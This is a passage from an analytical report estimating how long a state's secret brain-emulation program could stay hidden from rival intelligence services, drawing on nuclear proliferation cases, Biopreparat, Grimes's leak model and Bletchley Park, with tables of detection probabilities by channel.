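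*1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen 2024) describes a December 1960 American intelligence report that correctly said Dimona would include a plant for separating plutonium. All known later American assessments treated that question as unsettled until the late 1960s. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* reports that West German intelligence was still looking for proof of Israeli nuclear weapons in 1985.

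British intelligence made a similar mistake about India. In 1969 it told ministers that it could give six months' warning of an atmospheric nuclear test and longer warning of a full-scale underground test, but acknowledged that India could conceal preparations for a simple demonstration. India exploded a device underground in May 1974, and ministers got no such warning. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s, and finds that more information about a government's intentions did not by itself make the assessments more accurate. The sample is small, and both governments were often undecided about what they wanted.

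RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* finds that in cases including India's 1998 tests, American officials knew that the state wanted nuclear weapons and could probably build them, but not how much progress it had made. They first learned of the Indian tests from CNN. An analyst looking for a brain emulation program would start with much less information, because no government is known to want the technology.

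Practice also makes detection more accurate. By one coding of the cases, American assessments of which states were pursuing nuclear weapons were right just under half the time in 1957 and 1958, and 83 percent of the time between 1960 and 1966. Nobody has practiced recognizing an emulation program, so analysts who saw part of one would probably explain it as something familiar, such as a chip factory or an AI company's data center.

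### How often hiding worked, and for how long

Most states that tried to build nuclear weapons in secret failed. In *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang counts 29 states that made some effort toward nuclear weapons, of which 19 tried to build them and 10 succeeded. Six of the ten were large powers that built their bombs openly enough for Narang to call them sprinters. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea had the tolerance or support of a stronger ally. Only South Africa succeeded by hiding from everyone.

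Narang names Libya, Iraq and Syria as states that hid their programs and were caught. With one success, that makes a success rate of roughly one in four. If all nine states that tried and failed had been hiding, the rate would be one in ten. The nine include states that changed strategy along the way, so the rate is probably somewhere in between.

Even South Africa did not keep its nuclear weapons program fully secret. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that Soviet satellites had found a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon a test. South Africa completed its first bomb two years later. It had hidden its progress and the number of its weapons, but a rival knew about the program before it succeeded, so South Africa did not achieve the secrecy that an emulation program would need.

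Slow programs are more likely to be discovered. All the dedicated nuclear weapons projects that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later succeeded, and those three took about seventeen years. Secrecy only partly explains this, because many of the later projects had weaker managers and laboratories, although hiding may have made those weaknesses worse. An emulation program would probably last longer than most weapons programs, and it would have to solve an open scientific problem.

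Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a state with nuclear power stations is more likely to have a parallel weapons program detected and has more to lose from sanctions. He credits much of this to deliberate policy. A neuroscience program faces no international inspections like those for nuclear power.

Studies of proliferation more often record which states succeeded than measure how long each program went undetected, but the nine cases in the table allow a rough estimate of the delay. The median time from a program's start to foreign suspicion was about four years, with a range of one to nine. The median time from start to confirmation was about eight years, with a range of three to nineteen. Changing the starting dates moves these figures only slightly. If Natanz is counted from 1985, when Iran began its centrifuge research, the median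 for confirmation rises to about nine years and the median for suspicion stays at four. Nine cases, chosen because they are famous, are too few to support much more than these rough figures.

### The programs missing from the table

The table includes only programs that outsiders discovered or that their own governments revealed. It would not include a program that stayed secret until it succeeded or that closed quietly, so the true median lag may be longer. The success rate has the same problem, because Narang's ten would not include a state that built a bomb without anyone learning of it.

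South Africa almost became such a case. It dismantled its six bombs before President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993. If he had said nothing, outsiders would still have known about the Kalahari test site and strongly suspected a weapons program, and inspectors might have asked about missing uranium.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) accepts that the public would not know about a well-kept nuclear secret, but argues that there have probably been few. States want nuclear weapons largely to deter their enemies, which works only if those enemies know about the weapons. New leaders may also reveal what their predecessors hid, as Yeltsin did. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them.

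The argument from deterrence does not apply to emulation, because a state that wanted machine intelligence for research, planning or espionage could use an emulation in secret and might gain more by doing so. Biological weapons are a closer parallel. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty against them and gained nothing by announcing them, and the world learned of its program from an accident and a defector. The argument from changes of leadership still applies, because a program that lasted well over a decade would probably outlive at least one government.

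Recent programs are also underrepresented. A list drawn up in 2026 can include a program that began in 2015 only if outsiders found it within 11 years, so the list leaves out the best-hidden recent programs. The most recent program in the table is Fordow, which began in about 2006 and which outsiders suspected within a year or two.

Intelligence services often keep their discoveries secret, so public records overstate how long the programs in the table stayed hidden from rivals. When the American, British and French leaders exposed Fordow in September 2009, American officials said they had been watching it for several years. If Brugioni's account is true, the same happened with Dimona. Missing programs distort the figures the other way, and nobody can calculate which error is larger because the number of missing programs is unknown.

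### Biology or heavy industry

Uranium leaves microscopic particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth years later, and laboratories can tell from them how the uranium was processed. In 2003 such samples contradicted Iran's claim that it had not enriched uranium at home. Brain tissue leaves nothing comparable, so inspectors looking for an emulation program would lack this kind of evidence. In a scanning plant they would find osmium, gel, tissue sections and microscopes, which any large neuroscience institute also has. The work would differ in scale and purpose, and inspectors would have to learn its purpose from records and staff.

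Biopreparat is therefore the closest precedent for the mouse program and for a human program with fast light microscopes. A visitor could see everything in either program's plant and still be unable to disprove the cover story. Biopreparat had many times the staff that either program would need, and it lasted 16 years before a defector confirmed it. Connectomics specialists would be harder to hide than Soviet biologists were, because many have close colleagues abroad. Gomberg recognized a secret project at Dimona mainly from the way other scientists talked, and a visiting neuroscientist could do the same.

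A human brain emulation program that used electron microscopes would look more like Tarmiya. Rivals would see the plant, perhaps within a year, given how quickly analysts noticed the latest Iranian tunnels, but they might not know what it was. According to the National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), the main problem in finding undeclared stocks is knowing where to look, though known types of weapons bunker are easy to recognize from above. Analysts know those bunkers because they have seen many of them, but nobody has ever seen a plant for scanning human brains.

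The state would gain little protection if rivals mistook a guarded site drawing 100 megawatts for a weapons plant. They would have strong reasons to recruit its staff and question its suppliers, and perhaps to bomb it. Israel destroyed al-Kibar when American analysts could not yet link it to a weapons program. Any agents recruited inside the emulation site would soon learn that it handled brain tissue.

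A program that looked like ordinary biology would give rivals less reason to investigate. Treaties against nuclear and biological weapons have given governments a reason to employ people to search for them, yet those people typically took about four years to become suspicious. No treaty covers brain emulation, and probably no agency has the job of looking for it.

Rivals would also be less likely to discover an emulation program when it succeeded. A nuclear test shakes the ground, and the international monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's. The first run of an emulation would produce no such signal outside its data center.

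## Hiding the purpose behind open brain research

A state can conceal an emulation program more easily if it maps brains openly and hides only its plan to emulate one. It needs a cover story that accounts for its microscopes, specialists and computers, as Biopreparat's vaccine work accounted for its laboratories. Governments already openly fund most steps of the emulation pipeline for reasons unrelated to emulation.

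### What governments fund openly

Nothing in the public record suggests that any program described here is a front. These programs matter to an analyst because they show which activities already have an accepted explanation.

The American program, BRAIN CONNECTS, is part of the BRAIN Initiative at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It began in 2023 with 11 grants, which NIH expected to total $150 million over five years. *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, an NIH call for proposals posted on May 28, 2026, offers about $10 million in the first year for three to six more projects. It describes a ten-year effort to lay the groundwork for treating brain disorders. Methods for the mouse must trace connections from cell to cell at the synapse, but methods for humans and monkeys need only show which regions are linked by long nerve fibers.

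MICrONS had a purpose much closer to emulation. IARPA's *MICrONS* describes the aim as closing the gap between human analysts and pattern-recognition software by "reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". Headlines that IARPA lists put the cost at $100 million. The two organizations that tested the results were Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Johns Hopkins APL, which does much of its work for the US military and now also supports BRAIN CONNECTS.

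Yet the MICrONS consortium publicly released its reconstruction in 2021. GeekWire reported that it covered 120,000 neurons and about 80,000 other cells. Ten papers followed in *Nature* journals in 2025. IARPA says the program produced image-recognition software that handled noise better, which is far from a running copy of the tissue. An intelligence agency can evidently fund brain mapping with the stated aim of building better machines and still make the results public.

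SYNAPSE, the network of synchrotrons, has members in eight places, from South Korea to Jordan, according to Academia Sinica's *Synapse*. NSCC Singapore's *Ambitious project to map the human brain by 2024* gives the hope of treating dementia as the reason for the work. The network missed the 2024 target. Hwu, who runs the consortium, calls the human connectome a "century-long goal" in *SYNAPSE*, a talk abstract from March 2025. He also mentions software that detects synapses automatically, which is hard to reconcile with images too coarse to show them.

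China's work is the broadest. Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025) describes a 25-year consortium, launched in Shanghai in September 2025, to map marmoset, macaque and human brains. Its chair, Mu-ming Poo, helped shape the China Brain Project, one of the country's largest basic research programs. The consortium aims to catalog cell types, their gene activity and their projections across the brain. Its central hub is to image tissue at submicron scale, supply members with human brains from autopsies and run a data-sharing platform. *The China Brain Multi-omics Atlas Project (CBMAP)* (2026) describes plans for a molecular reference map of more than 1,000 human brains to study aging and psychiatric disorders.

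None of the four programs is mapping a whole human brain at synaptic resolution. A state that wanted to emulate a mouse brain could describe its scan in the same words as existing grants. The Allen Institute's grant, for example, runs until August 2028 and has whole mouse brain connectomics in its title. For a human brain, the state would have to extend that explanation further than anyone has in public.

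### Which cover story fits which stage

Medical research is a more plausible cover for collecting brain tissue and using microscopes than for modeling a brain. An Alzheimer's project has good reason to collect human brains and examine their synapses, but it rarely needs every synapse in one brain, because researchers would usually learn more from samples from many patients.

AI research provides cover for the later stages. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding* reports that the initiative has made NeuroAI (using brain research to improve AI and AI to improve brain research) one of its four priorities for the next decade. A team fitting models to brain data as NeuroAI research would attract little notice.

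A state could also call its emulation a digital twin. Stanford's team plans to train its digital twin on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, and The Transmitter reports that the university would not say how much donors are giving. An undisclosed budget is therefore a poor sign of a secret purpose. The source of the data is a better clue, because only a twin built from a synaptic map could be an emulation.

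A state that gives different audiences different reasons for mapping the brain risks having those reasons compared, a risk Israel also ran at Dimona. The health ministry might say the map is for treating dementia, the science ministry might mention machine intelligence, and a grant database might list something else. An honest program could have all three purposes, so analysts should look for contradictions, such as a dementia study that uses only young, healthy brains.

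### Six signs of emulation

The table lists six items that would be useful in an emulation program. Each number is a rough judgment of how many times more likely an analyst would be to see the item in an emulation program than in ordinary brain mapping. A value of 1 means that seeing the item doesn't help the analyst distinguish between the two.

| Sign | Mouse program | Human program |
|---|---|---|
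| Whole brains preserved for synaptic detail | 1 | 10 |
| Molecular labeling throughout a brain | 1 | 2 |
| Activity and wiring recorded from the same tissue | 1 | 5 |
| A virtual body for the model | 2 | 5 |
| Results withheld after public scanning | 3 | 3 |
| Secure computing beside the microscopes | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

**Preserved human brains.** Synapses start to break down soon after death, and ordinary brain banks often receive a brain hours later. Such tissue is good enough for studying genes and proteins, so a collection of 1,000 brains like the Chinese atlas's is not evidence of an emulation program. Neuroscientists working openly do not expect much more from preserved tissue. Andrew Parker, a member of the Shanghai consortium, told Science that it will never match what animal studies provide. An effort to fix whole human brains within minutes of death, with every synapse intact,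 would go well beyond what molecular studies need.

Even this sign has an innocent explanation. Nectome, an American start-up, wants to preserve its customers' brains in nanometer detail for a century or more, and its founder expects that computers will eventually emulate them, according to *Afterlife*, an essay reposted on the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva. About half a dozen companies now offer to preserve brains or whole bodies. A state could fund one as medical research, but a company could also do the same work with no state involved. This is still the strongest of the six signs, but it would be hard to spot because a program needs only a few good brains and one cooperative hospital.

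**Molecular labeling.** Emulation needs molecular detail that electron microscope images lack, but many other researchers want it too. Drug companies want to know where receptors are, and Wellcome recommends supplementing a mouse connectome with smaller samples that are also labeled for molecules or imaged while active. In August 2025 the Allen Institute won an NIH grant, now worth $4.3 million, to combine LICONN with cell type identification, according to the government awards database HigherGov. Labeling would suggest emulation only if a program labeled an entire human brain and favored molecules that set a neuron's electrical behavior, such as ion channels, over markers of disease.

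Recording activity and mapping wiring in the same tissue is standard practice in mice. The MICrONS teams showed mice films and online videos while recording from the visual cortex, then cut the same tissue into about 25,000 layers, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*. MICrONS publishes both kinds of data on its portal.

Recording from brain tissue and later examining the same tissue is much rarer in humans. Surgeons sometimes remove a little tissue that they have recorded from, and a patient with implanted electrodes may donate their brain so that pathologists can see how the implant affected it. Both cases involve a few cubic millimeters of tissue around an electrode. Long recordings from many regions of a living person's brain, followed by preservation of the whole brain for synaptic scanning, would be difficult to explain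 as patient care.

A virtual body lets researchers compare a model's behavior with an animal's. Eon Systems, an American company, connected a model based on the public FlyWire map to a simulated fly from a Lausanne laboratory that studies how flies move. The simulated fly walked, groomed itself and drank. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that Eon wants to do the same with a mouse and then a human.

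Roboticists, animators and designers of artificial limbs also build virtual bodies, mostly without any brain map. A virtual mouse is therefore weak evidence of an emulation program, but a detailed human body built to take input from a model with tens of billions of neurons would be stronger. Because a virtual body is just software, an analyst would probably learn of it only from staff or contracts.

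**Withheld results.** A program that announces its scan and shows sample images but then publishes no wiring may have innocent reasons for the delay. Proofreading takes years, the families of human donors may want privacy, companies protect inventions, and grants can end early. The MICrONS teams published their main papers four years after releasing the data, which shows that a long wait for papers is normal. A program that published papers about its methods while keeping its maps closed would be reversing that order, and analysts should ask why.

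Withholding the brain map weakens the state's claim that the map exists to help medicine. But publishing it gives rivals the most expensive part of the work and leaves the state with only a lead in modeling.

**Secure computing** is the weakest sign, because open brain research also has reasons to use it. Images of a single mouse brain can fill an exabyte, which is a reason to put computers near the microscopes, and medical privacy laws require hospitals to guard patient data. The Transmitter reports that the BRAIN Initiative already holds nearly 12 petabytes in nine separate repositories, and its director expects exabytes eventually. Hwu lists secure storage shared by ten or more synchrotrons among SYNAPSE's aims. An analyst can learn slightly more from the type of machine. Neuron tracing is easy to divide among loosely connected processors, so a cluster with very fast links between its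 chips would suggest a plan to run a large model there, though an AI laboratory would buy the same cluster.

### Combining the signs

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred large human brain-mapping programs is secretly meant for emulation. An analyst who learned that one of these programs was preserving whole brains in synaptic detail would raise the probability that it was meant for emulation from 1 percent to about 9 percent. If the program also withheld its maps, the probability would rise to about 23 percent, and evidence of a virtual human body would raise it to about 60 percent. For a mouse program with the same 1 percent starting probability, withheld results and a virtual mouse together would raise it to only 6 percent.

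The arithmetic assumes that the signs are independent, which they are not. A government that is secretive about all its science would withhold results and restrict access to its computers whatever the program was for, so the two signs together are only slightly stronger evidence than one. An analyst can allow for this by comparing the program with other research in the same country. If a genetics institute publishes freely and the brain institute does not, the brain institute's secrecy is stronger evidence of a hidden purpose.

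The result depends as much on the analyst's initial estimate as on the signs. No government has announced that it wants to emulate a human brain, and an analyst who started with a probability of one in a thousand would reach about 13 percent after seeing the same three signs in a human program. The signs can justify a closer look, but they cannot establish the program's purpose without a document or a witness.

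### What an open program reveals

An open program gives access to the scientists best able to see through its cover story. The Shanghai consortium began with nine institutions from seven countries, and more than 100 scientists from 25 countries take part as individuals. Dong Won Kim, a member from Aarhus University in Denmark, told Science that no single institute or nation could map the primate brain comprehensively at the scale required. If he is right, a state that maps such brains openly will need foreign partners, who will expect to see data and ask about gaps in it. Scientists outside the consortium can also observe some of its activity. Hongkui Zeng, who directs the Allen Institute for Brain Science, attended the launch although her institute has not joined.

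Political tension is reducing this kind of contact. No American institution has joined the consortium. NIH now sends award money to foreign partners only under calls specifically for international projects, although it still permits unfunded collaboration and purchases of special equipment abroad. With fewer scientists working in both countries, either one could hide a program's real purpose for longer.

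Funding rules also constrain a program. The NIH call requires applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data, set annual milestones, and estimate the time and money their method would need for a whole brain. Agency staff help run the projects, and the grantees meet each year. NIH lists public archives that may suit the data, including one for electron microscope images, so anyone can check whether a team has deposited what it promised. But these rules apply only to NIH grants. A ministry of defense could fund the same work on other terms, and an analyst who saw a mapping team leave an open grant for such funding would have reason to look more closely.

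Ethics review probably does less to expose a hidden purpose. American rules on human subjects research protect living people and don't cover much of the work on tissue from the dead. Committees that do review a project look mainly at consent and the risk to patients, and seldom ask how the data might be used in twenty years. Standards also differ between countries. Researchers in China face fewer regulatory barriers to invasive procedures on living monkeys, according to Science, though Poo has promised that the consortium will meet or exceed the standards of every member country.

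Ethics rules require a donor program to record how many brains it takes, from whom and with whose permission. If the consent form mentions a working digital copy of the brain, every family that signs learns the program's purpose. Leaving this out deceives the donors, and the doctors who collect the signatures may be unwilling to take part.

### Purchases that look normal

A country that had announced a mouse connectome project could order 20 multibeam microscopes without further explanation, because Wellcome's plan for such a project, as Schons reports it, calls for 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. The same order would be difficult to explain as equipment for inspecting chips. The public project would also explain the diamond knives, the data storage and the visiting engineers.

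Such equipment is also spreading. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (October 2026) describes a plan by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind FlyWire. He wants to run smaller volume electron microscopy projects at the University of Vermont for biologists who lack access to the technology. If others follow, it will be even harder to infer a buyer's purpose from an order for one or two machines, but many more people will be able to recognize a connectomics laboratory when they visit one.

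This cover works only for purchases of a plausible size. The BRAIN Initiative's budget peaked at $680 million in 2023 and fell to $321 million in 2025. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reported this spring that the initiative would lose another $195 million in fiscal year 2027 when one funding stream ends. The microscopes for a human program by electron microscopy would cost $7.6 to $15.2 billion a year over ten years. That is 11 to 22 times the initiative's peak budget, and no government could present it as normal neuroscience spending. The mouse program's microscopes, at about $80 million, would fit inside a national brain program, as would the $270 million for a human program with fast light microscopes. However, uncompressed storage for that human program would cost too much to fit.

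### When another country does the scanning

A state may not need a mapping program of its own. Eon built its fly from a map that others had made and published, and amateurs have done similar things. According to a personal blog post, *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026), programmers put versions of the fly's brain into video games, trading bots and web browsers within weeks of its reconstruction. These are toys, and few would count as emulations under a strict definition, but their makers needed no microscopes, tissue or contact with the laboratories that made the map.

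Zeng expects a complete mouse connectome within 5 to 10 years. If it is published, any state with a modest computer cluster could try to emulate a mouse from it without leaving the traces that scanning does, so analysts should also watch countries without scanning plants. The public portals may offer some evidence, because scientists who build a model tend to need corrections or further detail. MICrONS takes scientific requests through its VORTEX project, and a series of requests from an institute that never publishes could be a sign of a hidden program.

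No such shortcut is in sight for a human brain. American grants require only maps of the links between regions, the Shanghai consortium plans submicron images that would probably miss many synapses, and SYNAPSE's images do not show individual synapses. A state that wanted to emulate a human brain would have to map the synapses itself, and open research currently provides the least cover for that stage.

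## Estimating how long the program would stay hidden

A cover story can explain a building or an order for microscopes, but it does not stop staff from talking. Leaks are also the only route to discovery with a published formula, so the estimate starts with them.

### Grimes's model of leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to test popular claims such as that NASA faked the Moon landings. He assumed that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance each year of giving it away, on purpose or by accident, and that a single leak is enough to expose it. If N people know the secret and each has a yearly chance p of leaking it, the chance that it has come out after t years is

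L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that nobody leaks in a given year, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that somebody does. Grimes treats this as a steady yearly rate of exposure. When N × p is small, the bracketed expression is close to N × p and the result depends almost entirely on person-years, so 1,000 people working for ten years run about the same risk as 2,000 people working for five.

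Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. For each, he took the number of people who might have known and the number of years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50 percent by then.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) ran the PRISM surveillance program for about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. With all 30,000 NSA staff counted, p is 4.09 in a million.
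- The Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis in the Tuskegee study for 25 years, until 1972. With 6,700 staff, p is 4.2 in a million.
- The FBI's forensic laboratory went on using unsound methods for six years after one of its scientists began to complain. With 500 staff, p is 245 in a million, about 60 times the PRISM figure.

He used the lowest of the three for his main results, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. The table applies his formula to three headcounts. A staff of 2,000 would roughly suit the mouse program, or a human program with fast light microscopes and good proofreading software. A human program using electron microscopy would need several thousand operators just to align its machines, and builders, technicians and guards could bring the total to 30,000. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak.

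| People who know | Exposed within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years | Time to an even chance | Within 10 years at the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4% | 8% | 12% | 85 years | 98% |
| 30,000 | 44% | 68% | 82% | 6 years | over 99.9% |
| 130,000 | 87% | 98% | 99.8% | 1.7 years | over 99.9% |

The six years in the middle row come from the PRISM case, which Grimes used to set the rate, so they are not a prediction. The last column matters more because it shows that, for a staff of 2,000, the choice between his lowest and highest rates determines the estimate of how long the program would stay hidden.

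For 130,000 people, the formula gives a 71 percent chance of exposure within three years. It is therefore only mildly surprising that the Manhattan Project avoided exposure, especially since most of its workers did not know the secret. The project recorded one leak for every 130 person-years. At that leak rate, Grimes's lowest exposure rate implies that only about one leak in 1,900 would be serious enough to expose a program, and his highest implies about one in 30.

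Grimes published a *Correction* five weeks later for cases where the headcount changes. The yearly rate then has to be added up over time instead of multiplied by t. A program that grew steadily from zero to 2,000 people over ten years would run about half the risk in the table, or 4 percent. Turnover raises the risk, because people who leave still know what they saw, so the formula should count former staff too.

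The formula also understates the risk for very large groups, because its yearly rate can never exceed one, however many people are involved. This ceiling depends on whether the calculation runs in years or weeks. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes used the same leak rate scaled to weeks and found that a plot by drug companies with 887,000 employees would reach an even chance of exposure in 11 weeks. The yearly version gives 37 weeks for the same number of people, though the two versions agree almost exactly for a group of 2,000.

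### Objections to the model

Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) gives the fullest criticism. Hagen, an independent scholar, thinks people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. Some of his examples, such as supposed confessions to the Kennedy assassination, are weak, but his objections to the arithmetic are better.

Grimes took his cases only from secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that did not. He acknowledges this bias but thinks his other choices were cautious enough to outweigh it. If four secrets of similar size had survived just as long for every one that was exposed, the chance of exposure by that point would have been 20 percent instead of 50 percent, and the leak rate would be roughly a third of his estimate.

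The size of an institution is also a poor guide to how many people know its secrets. Few of the NSA's 30,000 employees could have known about PRISM, but Grimes deliberately counted them all because a larger number of conspirators gives a lower leak rate per person. The resulting rate applies only to other institutions counted whole, where most of the staff know nothing about the secret. If 1,000 people had known about PRISM, the rate would be 123 in a million per person per year, and a program of 2,000 people who all knew the secret would have an 89 percent chance of exposure in ten years instead of 8 percent. Nearly everyone in an emulation program would know that the work involved mapping a brain, so Grimes's lowest rate is probably too low for it.

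These two corrections work in opposite directions, and no data show which is larger.

Hagen also disputes that one leak is enough to expose a program. Before Snowden, Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward. The press and Congress paid some attention, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. The Tuskegee researchers had published their study's results in medical journals for years, and Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the study before he succeeded.

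This is a good objection to a model of public scandal, but it weakens the case for secrecy from a foreign government. An intelligence service could have read Klein's allegations in 2006 and investigated them without having to convince a newspaper. The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen cites, makes the related point that the people who exposed the three scandals had not taken part in them. Hagen replies that they still worked inside the institutions. For an emulation program, N should therefore include the accountant and the building manager as well as the scientists.

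Grimes assumed that p stays constant, although he expected it to differ between conspiracies depending on how committed the participants were. It could also change during a program. Staff who believed they were helping dementia patients might become more likely to talk once they learned that the program had another purpose, while a war might make staff less likely to talk.

As Grimes says, the model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, so it covers only one way a rival could find a program. It estimates the time until the public finds out, which may be decades after a rival does.

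### Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center, is a good test because so many people kept its secret for so long. The center and its outstations employed nearly 10,000 people by early 1945. The wider public did not learn that they had been reading German ciphers until 1974, when former air force intelligence officer Frederick Winterbotham described the work in a book.

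If 10,000 people kept the secret for those 29 years, Grimes's lowest rate gives a 69 percent chance that it would have come out sooner. A secret would still last that long about one time in three, so Bletchley Park is consistent with the lowest rate. At the FBI rate, the chance of lasting 29 years is less than one in a billion. Either that rate is wrong for a disciplined wartime organization or most of the staff knew too little to reveal anything important. Many did only clerical work or tended machines, and all were bound by the Official Secrets Act.

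Bletchley Park is famous because its secret lasted, so it biases estimates in the opposite direction from Grimes's three scandals. It also supports Hagen's point that a leak may change nothing, since few people in Britain noticed when a Polish book in 1967 and a French book in 1973 described the breaking of the Enigma cipher.

The Soviet Union learned that Britain was reading German messages long before the public did. John Cairncross, who had probably already given Moscow the British report on the atomic bomb, went to work at Bletchley Park in 1942 and passed decoded German messages to his Soviet contact. Counting from the start of the war, the detection lag was therefore about 35 years if detection means public exposure, and at most three or four years if it means confirmation by a foreign service. Germany, from which Britain most needed to hide the work, never found out. A model based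 on leaks to the public predicts neither the early Soviet discovery nor Germany's failure to find out.

### Combining five channels

Besides leaks, a rival could discover a program through espionage, satellite images, purchases, or scientists who stop publishing. Suppose each of these five channels has its own yearly chance of revealing the program, written q₁ to q₅. If the channels are independent and the chances stay the same, the chance of discovery within T years is

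P = 1 − [(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)(1 − q₄)(1 − q₅)]^T

The product in brackets is the chance that every channel fails to reveal the program in a given year, and the program stays hidden only if this happens in all T years. Small chances of detection therefore add up quickly. With five channels at 5 percent a year each, a rival would have a 23 percent chance of discovering the program in any one year and a 92 percent chance over ten years.

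That result is too high, because the channels are not independent. A police state that stops its scientists from traveling also makes them harder to recruit and less likely to talk. A state that builds its own microscopes has no foreign suppliers who could reveal the program, and it may train its own specialists as well, so nobody abroad notices that they don't publish. If one channel fails to expose the program in such a state, the others probably fail too. In the extreme case, where all five channels succeed or fail together, the chance of detection is the same as for one channel, 5 percent a year and 40 percent over ten years.

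Correlation between channels makes it less likely that a rival gets any clue, but more likely that a rival with one clue gets the rest. The second effect matters when a rival needs several clues to understand what it has found. A purchase record and a satellite image of the same site are more useful if they arrive together than if they arrive in different years. At Dimona, one good clue helped analysts interpret reports already on file.

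Discovery through any channel requires someone to receive the information and recognize that it matters, and perhaps nobody has that job. If w is the chance that at least one capable rival is paying attention, the chance of discovery becomes w × P. If w is one half, that chance never exceeds one half, however long the program lasts. Inattention also tends to persist. An intelligence service with no neuroscientist on its staff this year will probably have none next year, so the extra years of a long program raise the chance of discovery less than the formula implies.

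### Estimates for the three programs

Nobody has measured the figures in the next two tables, which are useful mainly for showing how the parts of the estimate fit together. The figures cover all capable rivals combined and assume that at least one is paying attention. Each cell gives a low and a high assumption.

We assume the mouse program lasts eight years, with two to set up, four to scan and two to fit the model. We assume the human programs last fifteen, with three to equip the plant, ten to scan and two to fit the model. Two years is optimistic for modeling. The light microscopy column assumes that imaging becomes a hundred times faster. If imaging stays at 2025 speeds, the electron microscopy column would be a better guide.

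A rival has discovered a program's existence if it has identified a particular site or group as doing large secret work, even if it is wrong about what the work is.

| Yearly chance of discovering existence | Mouse program | Human program, fast light microscopy | Human program, electron microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 1–5% | 1–5% | 10–30% |
| Espionage | 1–5% | 1–5% | 5–20% |
| Satellite images | 0–1% | 0–1% | 30–80% |
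| Purchases | 1–8% | 1–4% | 30–80% |
| Publication silence | 1–5% | 1–5% | 2–10% |
| Any channel, one year | 4–22% | 4–19% | 59–98% |
| **Any channel, whole program** | **28–86%** | **45–95%** | **over 99.9%** |

The low figures for leaks use Grimes's lowest rate, which gives 0.8 percent a year for 2,000 people and 11 percent for 30,000. The high figure for the smaller programs, 5 percent, is about six times the low one but far below the 32 percent a year that the FBI rate implies. There are no comparable statistics for espionage. The high figure for purchases is larger for the mouse program than for fast light microscopy because the mouse program's order for electron microscopes would be more conspicuous.

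The low case for the mouse program shows how the columns work. Four channels each have a 99 percent chance of failing to detect the program in a given year, and satellites always fail, so the program has a 96.1 percent chance of staying hidden for the year. Over eight years that falls to 72.5 percent, which leaves about a 28 percent chance that a rival discovers it.

A rival discovers the purpose when it concludes that the program is meant to produce an emulation. This is the test that counts.

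| Yearly chance of discovering purpose | Mouse program | Human program, fast light microscopy | Human program, electron microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.5–3% | 0.5–3% | 2–10% |
| Espionage | 0.5–4% | 0.5–4% | 3–15% |
| Satellite images | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Purchases | 0–1% | 0–1% | 1–5% |
| Publication silence | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–2% |
| Any channel, one year | 1–9% | 1–9% | 6–29% |
| **Any channel, whole program** | **8–52%** | **14–75%** | **60–99%** |

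Nearly all the information about the program's purpose would come from people, through leaks or espionage. Purchases and missing papers would reveal little about it, and satellites nothing. The figures are higher for electron microscopy because that program would have more staff and because rivals would investigate a plant they could see.

The weapons programs provide a rough check. Their median lags were four years to suspicion and eight to confirmation, which correspond to 16 and 8 percent a year if the yearly chance is constant. The high assumptions for the two smaller programs, 19 to 22 percent for existence and 9 percent for purpose, therefore imply that emulation is about as easy to detect as a covert weapons program. The low assumptions imply that it is much harder to detect, which is reasonable for a technology with no treaty or inspectors.

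The same arithmetic gives detection lags. For the human program by fast light microscopy, an attentive rival would have an even chance of discovering that the program existed within 3 years on the high assumptions and 17 on the low ones. It would have an even chance of discovering the program's purpose within about 8 and 69 years, respectively. For an electron microscopy program, the rival would have an even chance of discovering its existence in the first year, before any scanning began, and an even chance of discovering its purpose after 2 to 11 years. That might still leave rivals several years to act, and they might act before learning the purpose, as Israel's bombing of al-Kibar showed.

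If the state maps brains openly and hides only its aim, the purpose table applies instead of the existence table, with adjustments in both directions. Purchases would no longer look odd, but foreign colleagues would have more chances to talk to people who knew the aim.

### Which assumption matters most

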